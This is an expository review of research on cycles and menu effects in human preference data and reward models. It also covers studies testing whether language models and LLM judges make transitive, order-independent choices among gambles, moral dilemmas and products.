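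The reward model can learn menu effects in the same way. A prompt that lists two beers differs from one that lists three, so the model can favour the target only when the decoy is on the list. It might still learn a weaker effect than people show, since a neural network tends to treat similar prompts alike. But the Bradley-Terry formula only makes people's judgements of rival answers to one question consistent, so it doesn't prevent a language model trained on the reward model from choosing inconsistently between gambles or beers.

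### Cycles among consistent annotators

Comparisons from many annotators can form a Condorcet cycle even if each annotator has a consistent ranking. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no such cycle. The result assumes that no pair splits the group exactly evenly.

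This is the earlier theorem about utility functions, applied to majority preferences instead of one person's. Checking every set of three responses is enough to detect cycles, since any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

The theorem concerns the order of the scores, not the percentages, and it doesn't guarantee that standard training will find scores in the right order. In this invented example, it doesn't:

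- 50% of annotators rank the responses A-B-C.
- 10% rank them A-C-B.
- 40% rank them B-C-A.

A is the first choice of 60% of annotators and beats both B and C by 60 to 40. B beats C by 90 to 10, so there is no cycle, and a reward model could get every majority right. But B's win rates add up to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and A's to only 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by these totals, so it puts B first and gives it a 54% chance of beating A.

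Liu and colleagues also ask how common cycles are. Three responses have six possible rankings, and when they simulated random mixes of the six, about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle. With n responses and at least three annotators, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This approaches certainty quickly as n grows. It holds if every annotator draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. It also holds in a more realistic model in which some responses are better than others. There, each response has a weight, and the annotator picks her first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then her second choice from those left, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits.

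They conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences accurately, but this wording makes the result sound worse than it is. A single cycle anywhere is enough to satisfy the theorem, and 100 responses contain 161,700 sets of three, any of which could form a cycle. The cycle may also be among responses that nobody needs to choose. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote.

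In the more realistic model, the probability that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight, so the population as a whole has no cycle. The cycles arise because a small panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance, and a reward model that smoothed them away would be correctly removing sampling error.

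Developers can't remove a cycle caused by lasting disagreement by hiring more annotators. If equal thirds of the population held the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The mathematics can't show how often people disagree in this way about AI responses.

### Choosing from more than two responses

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that a reward model can go wrong when annotators choose from more than two responses. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to a menu M of any size by dividing by the sum over everything on it:

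P(A | M) = exp(r(A)) / Σ exp(r(X)), summed over every response X in M.

The odds between A and B still depend only on their own scores, so the formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Xu and colleagues argue that preferences about text violate IIA because almost any message has others that mean the same thing. In their example, the possible guesses at a person's favourite pet are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Like the café's second tea, "feline" should take choices only from its equivalent, "cat", but a model that gives all three guesses equal scores predicts that adding "feline" cuts the share of "dog" from a half to a third.

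The same assumption can lead a reward model to score the less popular kind of answer higher. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and every menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers split the 60% evenly and get 30% each, while the third gets 40%. Scores that match these shares put the less popular kind ahead by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If every menu had one answer of each kind, the popular kind would lead by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

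Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also played the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more about the question the other 70%. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers they saw. The researchers then trained reward models on 800 choices of each kind:

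| Answers on each training menu | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| One from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 | about 70% |
| One from GPT-3.5, three from GPT-4 | below 50% |

When the simulated annotators chose among four answers, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer still got 30%. The reward model learned to prefer GPT-3.5's answers, even though most of the annotators had chosen GPT-4's. The experiment used one question, a small model and no human annotators, though Xu and colleagues report similar results with other questions. Choices would split the same way among people who fall into two groups, each preferring one kind of answer and indifferent between answers of that kind.

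Developers usually sample the menu from the language model they are training, which can make the problem worse as the model improves. In the simplified theory, the reward model scores the less popular kind of answer higher when the popular kind's share of the places on mixed menus (those containing both kinds) is larger than the share of people who want it. If the language model produces the popular kind 80% of the time and each menu has four answers, the popular kind fills about 66% of the places on mixed menus, so it gets the lower score even if 60% of people want it. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, fails under the same condition.

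Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because there is no third answer to draw choices away from either of the two. Most human feedback on text consists of pairs, so the harm to text models should be small. The risk is greater for image models, whose developers commonly ask users to pick one of several pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a larger menu into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws.

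The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, would not help in the Oppenheimer experiment. GPT-3.5's answer would get three wins over GPT-4 in 30% of cases, an average of 0.9 per menu, while GPT-4's answers would get one win over GPT-3.5 in the other 70%, an average of 0.7, so GPT-3.5 would still come out ahead. Asking annotators to rank all four answers would solve the problem, because all three GPT-4 answers would then beat GPT-3.5's in 70% of cases.

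Some training methods go wrong even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the logarithm of a response's own probability as its reward. Suppose 60% of people want a kind of answer that has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40% want a kind that has 100. To match the votes, each wording of the popular kind must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other kind. The popular kind then makes up 15 parts in 115, or 13%, of what the model produces. Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers, because they can be worded in more ways.

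### Near-duplicate responses

Near-copies of a response can change the fitted ranking, even though they can't split the vote when only two responses are compared at a time. Maximum likelihood chooses scores that reproduce each response's total wins, and those totals depend on which other responses are in the data.

In the worked example's cycle, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. Suppose we add four copies of C, for a total of five, and compare every pair equally often. Each copy of C beats any other copy half the time.

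| Response | Wins with one C | Wins with five Cs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.9 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.9 |
| B | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.1 |
| Each C | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.6 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.0 |

The fitted order changes from A, C, B to B, C, A, a complete reversal, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

Adding an option can reverse a fitted ranking even when every annotator's preferences are transitive. In the example where 60% of annotators put A first, nearly everyone regards C as a worse version of B. A outranks B when C is left out of the data, but including C lifts B above A because B beats C so easily. The fitting method causes this reversal, which resembles a decoy effect. Every annotator has a fixed ranking, so a trained system that favours B would not have inherited a decoy effect from them.

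Procaccia and colleagues borrow a requirement from voting theory, that adding a copy of an existing candidate should not change the winner. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response barely changes any of the scores, and they prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense. They propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies split the space around them, so together they count for about as much as one response.

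The request "Describe Paris" illustrates the problem. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model, trained on the original data, gave the highest average score to descriptions focused on romance. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those focused on art scored highest instead. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-copies.

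This is a constructed case, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice. Ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide as neatly by topic. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but annotators may see each response only once. Still, developers often sample several responses from the same model, so near-copies are likely to be common.

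### Cycles measured in human feedback

Few studies have directly measured cycles in people's judgements of AI responses. The best evidence on cycles across people comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes on 129 language models and found that models of choice that allow cycles predict new votes almost no better than a single score for each language model.

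Bakshi and colleagues found that single scores misstate the odds between closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of the 7,797 untied votes between them, but their results against other models imply only 60.3%. Votes between versions of the same model were as one-sided as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a score gap 37% larger than the actual one. Bakshi and colleagues' explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so visitors tend to agree on which is better. This error can't create a cycle, because a wider gap makes the majority larger without changing which model wins.

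*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) reports a lower figure. It looked at sets of three language models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third in most Chatbot Arena votes. The fitted Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of these sets. The other 23% is not a count of cycles, because it could also include narrow majorities from a handful of votes and cases like the one above, in which the fit ranks the majority's favourite second. If many of them were stable cycles, the models that allow cycles should have predicted new votes better.

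Chatbot Arena can still hide cycles in judgements of individual responses. Each model's win rate is an average over thousands of prompts, so a cycle on one prompt can cancel an opposite cycle on another. Bakshi and colleagues also tested menus of three answers, using language models rather than people as judges, and found that a near-copy of one answer took votes mainly from that answer.

No one appears to have measured cycles within one person's preferences. That would require the same person to judge all three pairs among the same three responses, preferably more than once. *Skywork-Reward-V2* supports its statement that human preferences are often intransitive with a citation rather than a count. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) noted that nobody had assembled a dataset of intransitive human preferences. Researchers who build reward models that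 can represent cycles have instead made their own test data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), for example, took ratings of responses and switched the criterion from one pair to the next, so that honesty decided one comparison and helpfulness another. Such data can show that a model is able to learn a cycle, but not that people produce cycles.

Even a large dataset may not show whether human preferences are intransitive. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but tested only AI judges for transitivity. Nearly all of the human preferences came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers inferred that people preferred one comment to another if it was posted later and still had a higher score. Since each comment has one score, these preferences cannot form a cycle, even if the voters' actual preferences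 did.

Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that failing to find cycles would not prove that people's judgements are transitive. The usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset will nearly always pass. Toyoda's test assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and checks whether the data rule that out. So far Toyoda has run it only on simulated data, but the formula implies that if A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each 60% of the time, researchers would need about 105 independent comparisons of each pair to confirm transitivity at the usual 5% level.

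## Tests of whether language models choose intransitively

Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results, so they can measure its choice probabilities more precisely than a person's. Several groups have looked for cycles this way, some using statistical tests that Regenwetter, his colleagues and others first developed for people. Their results differ, partly because they average over different things.

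### Gambles designed for people

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober's 2025 paper, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, was a forerunner to their 2026 study. It tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on gambles from human experiments. Half were base models, and half were "chat" or "instruct" versions, which Meta had fine-tuned to hold conversations and follow instructions.

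The study used five sets of five gambles, three attributed to Tversky and two from a later experiment. Each pair appeared in both orders and in six formats. The formats gave the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. Ten random seeds allowed the answers to vary, giving 60,000 choices in total. Each model made 20 choices per pair in each gamble set and format, as many as each of Tversky's participants made.

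The models had to complete the sentence "I choose Gamble" with a single token, so they could not reason before answering. Song and colleagues imposed this limit because some base models did not settle on one answer when they could write more. For example, one chose the first gamble, then the second, then neither.

For each set of choices, the researchers compared a transitive model with an unconstrained one that allows any choice probabilities. They used a Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the data under the transitive model divided by their probability under the unconstrained one. They counted a factor below 0.316, or odds of about three to one against the transitive model, as substantial evidence of a violation. They tested two transitive models, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings, which gave 600 Bayes factors in all.

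Only 11 of the 600 fell below the threshold, ten for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from prompts that combined percentages with dollar signs, although the gambles were the same in every format.

This is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders. A model that always answered "1" would choose each gamble in a pair exactly half the time, which would satisfy both conditions. One of the gamble sets, as the paper lists it, was also too easy, because its third gamble has a better chance of winning and a larger prize than the fourth and fifth, so those pairs involve no trade-off.

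Pooling also matters for the difference between the base and fine-tuned versions. Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the answers more variable, but making them less variable could also produce violations. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, it must choose A over C at least 90% of the time to fit a mixture of orderings. If it chooses at 50% on the first two pairs, any rate on the third fits. Nearly indifferent base models would therefore pass easily, while a more decisive fine-tuned model could fail because of a small inconsistency.

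*Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility, which include transitivity. But it also cites researchers who built money pumps, sequences of trades that extract value from a model, so the remaining inconsistencies can be exploited.

### Several orderings in one model

Most methods for measuring a language model's preferences assume that the model has one score for each option and that any contradictions are noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

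In four tasks, the models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which members of the public judged how self-driving cars should behave when a collision is unavoidable. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the question, both orders of the items, and random letters as labels.

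The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C).

Suppose every option has a fixed score and the same kind of independent noise. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A should beat C at least as reliably as A beats B or B beats C, because the gap in scores is wider. Chawla and colleagues measured how far P(A, C) fell short of this in each triple and averaged the shortfalls. Some shortfall will appear by chance, so they simulated 1,000 datasets in which the probability of choosing one item over another depended only on the gap between their overall win rates.

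The real shortfall was larger than chance could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained when the researchers analysed each wording and presentation order separately, so it did not come from pooling different prompts. In these separate analyses, the typical excess over chance was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations but more than nine points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

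The result reported by Chawla and colleagues rules out models with one underlying ordering and noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. They describe it as ruling out any random utility model, which is too broad, because random utility models in general need neither assumption about the noise. Suppose A has a higher average utility than B, and B than C, but C's utility varies much more than the others'. A could then be chosen over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C about 69% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to be chosen over C at least 90% of the time, so it fails even though the preferences don't form a cycle. A random utility model that mixes several orderings can also violate the condition.

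### The mixture Bradley-Terry model

The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose is a mixture of orderings with noise. In their mixture Bradley-Terry model, a chooser has up to five sets of scores and draws one of them for each comparison, picking set k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then tosses a fair coin, which allows for questions on which the model has no real preference. Otherwise it follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula with the scores from set k. Altogether,

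P(A, B) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))))].

Each set of scores is transitive, but the mixture can violate weak stochastic transitivity, just as three voters with transitive preferences can produce a Condorcet cycle. The fitting procedure favours few sets over many. The researchers summarise the result with an effective number of sets, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 1 if one set has all the weight and 3 if three sets share it equally.

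A model with five sets of scores will always fit the data it was fitted to better than a model with one, so the researchers tested the models on choices they had held out. They hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. The mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single set of scores in most cases. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

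Human votes on the same Moral Machine dilemmas also split into several sets of scores. The largest, with 59% of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, ranks doctors, executives and lawful pedestrians above children and pregnant women. A third has the remaining 15%. The effective number of sets is about 2.6 for people, while for the models it ranges from 1.0 (Gemma 4 31B) to 4.9 (DeepSeek-R1 14B). Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the main human one, with a correlation of 0.68. The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B has two main sets that resemble neither of the two largest human ones, and its overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4's.

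The human votes came from a crowd, so the 59% and the 26% may be different people, each with a stable ranking. A model's sets of scores describe conflicting answers from one system. So people and models can have similar effective numbers for quite different reasons.

The mixture also doesn't account for all the inconsistency that Chawla and colleagues found. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit gave practically all the weight to one set of scores, even though the earlier test had rejected a single ordering with uniform noise. The clearest case is OLMo 3 on half-lives, which had an excess shortfall of nearly eight points, one of the largest in the study, but an effective number of sets of only 1.0. DeepSeek-R1's effective number was 4.9, almost the maximum that the mixture allows, but in simulations the method recovered five sets less accurately than smaller numbers.

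On questions of fact, a set of scores may represent a mistake rather than a point of view. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but among the 50 cities it ranked third in DeepSeek-R1's two smaller sets of scores, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in the largest set. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the conflict of values they see in the moral dilemmas. However, the same formula fits both, so a good fit cannot show whether a model's moral choices come from confusion or from conflicting values.

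### Moral trade-offs, one prompt at a time

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) adapted the human experiment on moral choices described earlier. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on one-sentence stories, in each of which someone violates one of seven moral principles. In these stories, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty), and an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

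The stories came in six groups of seven, from severe to mild. Each group had 21 pairs, and each of the five models judged every pair in both orders. Counting each order separately gives 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. The prompt asked which situation was morally worse and told the model to answer with only a number. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" for the model's first token. These probabilities are exact, so there is no sampling error, but the models had to answer without reasoning.

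Wasson and colleagues checked each choice set against three standards. The weakest is weak stochastic transitivity, which holds if one ranking predicts the more probable answer on every pair. A stricter version requires the model to follow the ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair. The third standard requires the choices to fit a mixture of orderings. With seven options, the triangle inequalities are no longer enough to test for such a mixture, so the researchers checked by computer whether the 21 probabilities could be a weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings.

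| Model | Sets fitting one order | Sets fitting one order at 90% or more | Sets fitting a mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Thirty-six of the 60 sets of answers fit one order, far more than expected by chance, since only 0.24% of the possible ways to answer 21 such questions are transitive. In 15 of the 24 sets that did not fit one order, only one of the 35 triples formed a cycle.

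The researchers found a more serious problem when they swapped the order of the two stories in every pair. In 26 of 30 cases, the swap changed either the ranking or the list of violations. In eight, it changed whether the choices fitted a single ranking. In one group of stories, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and the second least bad in the reversed order, and most of the other principles also changed places.

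A near-complete reversal like this suggests that the position of the stories mattered more than their content. A model that always picks the first option can produce an orderly ranking as well as cycles. If each pair is shown in alphabetical order, the model will choose A over B, B over C and A over C, and swapping the options in every pair will reverse the ranking.

Averaging hid the instability in the models' choices. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice sets, the averaged choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. The four models' rankings were nearly identical, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, and resembled the most common ranking among people. Yet the choices of Gemini, one of the four, had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 separate sets. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking for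 one group of stories in both orders, so the researchers' statement that the averaged rankings match no individual set is slightly too strong.

This is to be expected mathematically, because if sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of orderings, their average must too, and the average can fit even when the separate sets don't. When the swap reverses a model's preferences, the average moves towards 50%, where a mixture fits easily. Averaging can either remove or create violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose one set has probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0. Each follows a single order, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

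### Why one study favours mixtures and the other does not

These two studies seem to contradict each other. Chawla and colleagues explain cycles by a mixture of orderings, but Wasson and colleagues find that a mixture fits only 13 of 60 choice sets. Different definitions of "mixture" don't explain the conflict, because the mixture Bradley-Terry model is a special case of a mixture of orderings and so could not exactly reproduce any of the other 47 sets.

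The results differ partly because the two papers tested different things. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several sets of scores predict better than one, which can be true even if they don't predict very well. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture fits exactly. A model that chooses A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 97% of the time, fails this test, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01 and the limit is 1. At least three of the sets that failed this test followed one order at least 90% of the time on every pair, so they can't have exceeded any triangle inequality by more than 0.1. Wasson and colleagues don't report how far the failing sets were from a mixture, and some may have been very close.

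For the same reason, the 13 of 60 cannot be compared with the results for people. Tversky's participant with a sum of 1.15 passed the corrected test because, with only 20 choices per pair, a sum that high could be due to chance. A language model with a sum of 1.01 would fail, because its probabilities are exact.

Pooling probably explains more. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to choices pooled over four wordings and two orders. Wasson and colleagues' averages show that a mixture can fit pooled choices even when it fits none of the separate sets. If a model has one ranking for one wording and another for a different wording, the pooled choices will look like a mixture, even though the model's choices don't vary at random once the prompt is fixed. The separate analyses by wording and order don't settle this, because they tested only whether a single ordering with uniform noise could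 explain the choices. Fitting mixtures to each wording and order separately would show whether they still fit without pooling.

The studies also obtained the answers differently. Wasson and colleagues read the first token, before any reasoning could take place, while some of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, reason at length before they answer. One run might focus on the pedestrians' ages and the next on who was crossing lawfully, which would be close to drawing a different ranking each time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had the highest effective numbers on the Moral Machine, 4.9 and 3.9. But they differ from the other models Chawla and colleagues tested in many ways besides reasoning, and Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, which answer directly, also needed more than one set of scores on some tasks.

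It is unclear whether reasoning would have made the moral choices more transitive. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that models of several families and sizes complied more often when they reasoned first. However, some of the tasks stated a clear goal, such as maximising profit, so the models could calculate which option best met it. The question "Which is morally worse?" states no such goal. Reasoning also does not guarantee consistency, since Chawla and colleagues found excess inconsistency in models that had reasoned, even about facts.

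The items could also matter. Moral Machine pedestrians differ in a few recurring features, such as age, sex, profession and whether they are crossing legally. One set of scores can put age first and another lawfulness, and each applies to all 50 pedestrians. The seven stories in each of Wasson and colleagues' choice sets have little in common, so a model might compare cruelty to cats with infidelity to one's country on grounds it doesn't use in the next comparison. A mixture of a few rankings would then fit the model's choices badly. Neither study varied the items alone, so this is a guess.

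### Cycles in model judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers because human judgements are slow and expensive. A cycle in these judgements matters in practice because leaderboards often rank models by how often they beat one fixed opponent.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to the varied instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark commonly used for such comparisons. The answers came from four groups of three models. In some groups the models were close in quality, and in others they were far apart. Each judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of the instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%.

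Most of these cases involve ties rather than cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted a violation when, for example, A beat B and B beat C but A only tied with C. Without ties, the rate was below 3% for both judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high figure mainly reflects its preference for one position, which pulls the average of the two orders towards 50%. For more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of its three preferences depended on the order of the answers.

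Position also mattered for the stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo. When the three models were close in quality, all of its preferences stayed the same after the order of the answers was changed on 217 instructions, and its preferences were intransitive on only one of those. On the other 588 instructions, where at least one preference changed with the order, they were intransitive on 67. Xu and colleagues correctly conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but in this comparison 67 of the 68 violations occurred on instructions where the order affected the judge's preferences.

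Reasoning made intransitivity more common. When the researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to explain its thinking before it chose, position affected its judgements less often, but the share of instructions on which those judgements were intransitive rose from about 8% to 19%. Without ties, the share rose from about 3% to 6%. Tak and colleagues found the opposite, but GPT-4-Turbo is much older than today's reasoning models, and judging which of two similar essays is better is not much like choosing between a sure $5 and a gamble.

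GPT-4-Turbo's judgements of 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over all the instructions, but the strength of its preferences was inconsistent enough to affect the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the models by their results against a single opponent, using each of the 20 as the opponent in turn. Only a fifth of the models kept the same rank throughout.

Newer judges also produce cycles. In tests on long answers to questions, Jahan and colleagues found violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. But percentages from different studies are hard to compare. *TrustJudge* (2025), for instance, counts the groups of responses that contain at least one violation, so its measure tends to rise with group size even if the judge is just as consistent.

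A judge can also be free of cycles and still be unreliable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that someone who drew a new random ranking every day would never produce a cycle within a day, but would rank people differently each time. Someone else could report the same cycles every day and always end up with the same final ranking. The researchers therefore measure the two separately. For consistency within a run, they use a coefficient that the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced for human judges:

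ζ = 1 − (number of cycles of three) / (largest possible number).

With many options, at most about a quarter of the triples can be cycles, and random choices produce about the same share on average. So ζ is 1 for a perfectly transitive judge and close to 0 for a random one.

Pokharel and colleagues applied both measures to Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models that compared homeless people waiting for housing with each other, and patients waiting for emergency care with each other. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed most from one run to the next. Someone choosing a judge by its cycles alone would have picked Llama, whose decisions about individual patients were less stable than Qwen's.

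### Why a cycle does not show inheritance

Some of the inconsistencies in these studies almost certainly did not come from human preferences. Ranking Denver as both the third and the 41st largest of 50 cities is an error about a fact. Text may contain errors about populations, but official figures put cities in a transitive order. The effects of dollar signs and option order are also unlikely to have come from human preferences. Order can affect people's moral judgements too, so models might inherit some order effects, but a model that tends to answer "1" could have learned to do so from the format of its training examples.

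The moral experiments are a harder case because all 28 people in the original human experiment made choices that fitted a single ranking plus noise, so a model that copied one such person would be transitive. It could still acquire a Condorcet cycle by copying many people at once. Chawla and colleagues propose roughly this. They describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" because its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values. But they inferred the sets of scores from the model's answers alone, and did not trace any of them to a group of authors or annotators.

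Resembling people in other respects does not show that a model inherited their inconsistency either. Gemma 4 31B's ranking of the pedestrians was close to the main human ranking, but one set of scores was enough to describe its choices, while the people's votes needed several. In 2025, Song and colleagues counted the violations among Tversky's gambles but did not report the direction of the cycles, so Llama 3 8B Instruct may have cycled in the same direction as Tversky's participants or in the opposite one. Better evidence would be a model that contradicts itself on the same triples as people and in the same direction. Chawla and colleagues' human votes would allow that comparison for the Moral Machine.

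## Tests of whether language models show menu effects

A language model can choose consistently between pairs of options and still change its preference when a third option appears. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared this tendency in people and in their digital twins, which are language models prompted to answer as a particular person would. Each twin's prompt contained that person's answers to more than 500 questions, including 48 from experiments on biases in judgement.

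### New products for people and their digital twins

In one part of the study, 501 people and their twins each made three hypothetical purchases. One menu had two products, another added a decoy, and a third added an extreme option that made the target product a compromise between the other two. The researchers wrote new descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans, so the model could not have seen these menus in training.

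The table gives the estimated effects on the log-odds of choosing the target. A positive number is an effect in the predicted direction.

| Effect | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

The decoy effect appeared in people but not in their twins. The twins' estimate has a standard error of 0.14, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.51 to 0.03 and excludes the human figure of 0.18. However, the twins chose the target far more often than people did on every kind of menu. A decoy has little room to help an option that the chooser already strongly prefers, and Huber, Payne and Puto listed the absence of such a preference as one of the conditions for the effect.

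The compromise results are harder to interpret because the analysis measures the target's absolute share. The twins' negative result may mean only that some of them chose the new product. For the same reason, the human result is weak evidence against a compromise effect, and people who took longer to choose did show one.

The twins correctly predicted their own person's choice 58% of the time with two products and 59% of the time when a decoy was added. Peng and colleagues compare the 59% with the 33% expected from random guessing, but someone who ignored the decoy and guessed between the other two products would be right nearly 50% of the time.

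Twins did show a strong bias when the same project repeated a well-known organ donation experiment in its original wording. When donation was the default, 88% of twins and 61% of people chose to be donors. The default significantly affected the twins' choices but not the people's. A less familiar question about green energy gave the opposite result. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had seen the organ donation experiment in its training data. A test that reuses a published decoy menu could have the same problem.

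### Earlier decoy experiments

Older experiments found decoy effects in models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between job candidates. Adding a decoy candidate made the models more likely to choose the target, the candidate the decoy was meant to favor. The effect was strongest when numbers described the qualifications and the decoy was strictly worse than the target. An added candidate who was worse than both original candidates had little influence. People show the same pattern. The effect was not universal, and GPT-4 showed none in the first test with mechanical engineers.

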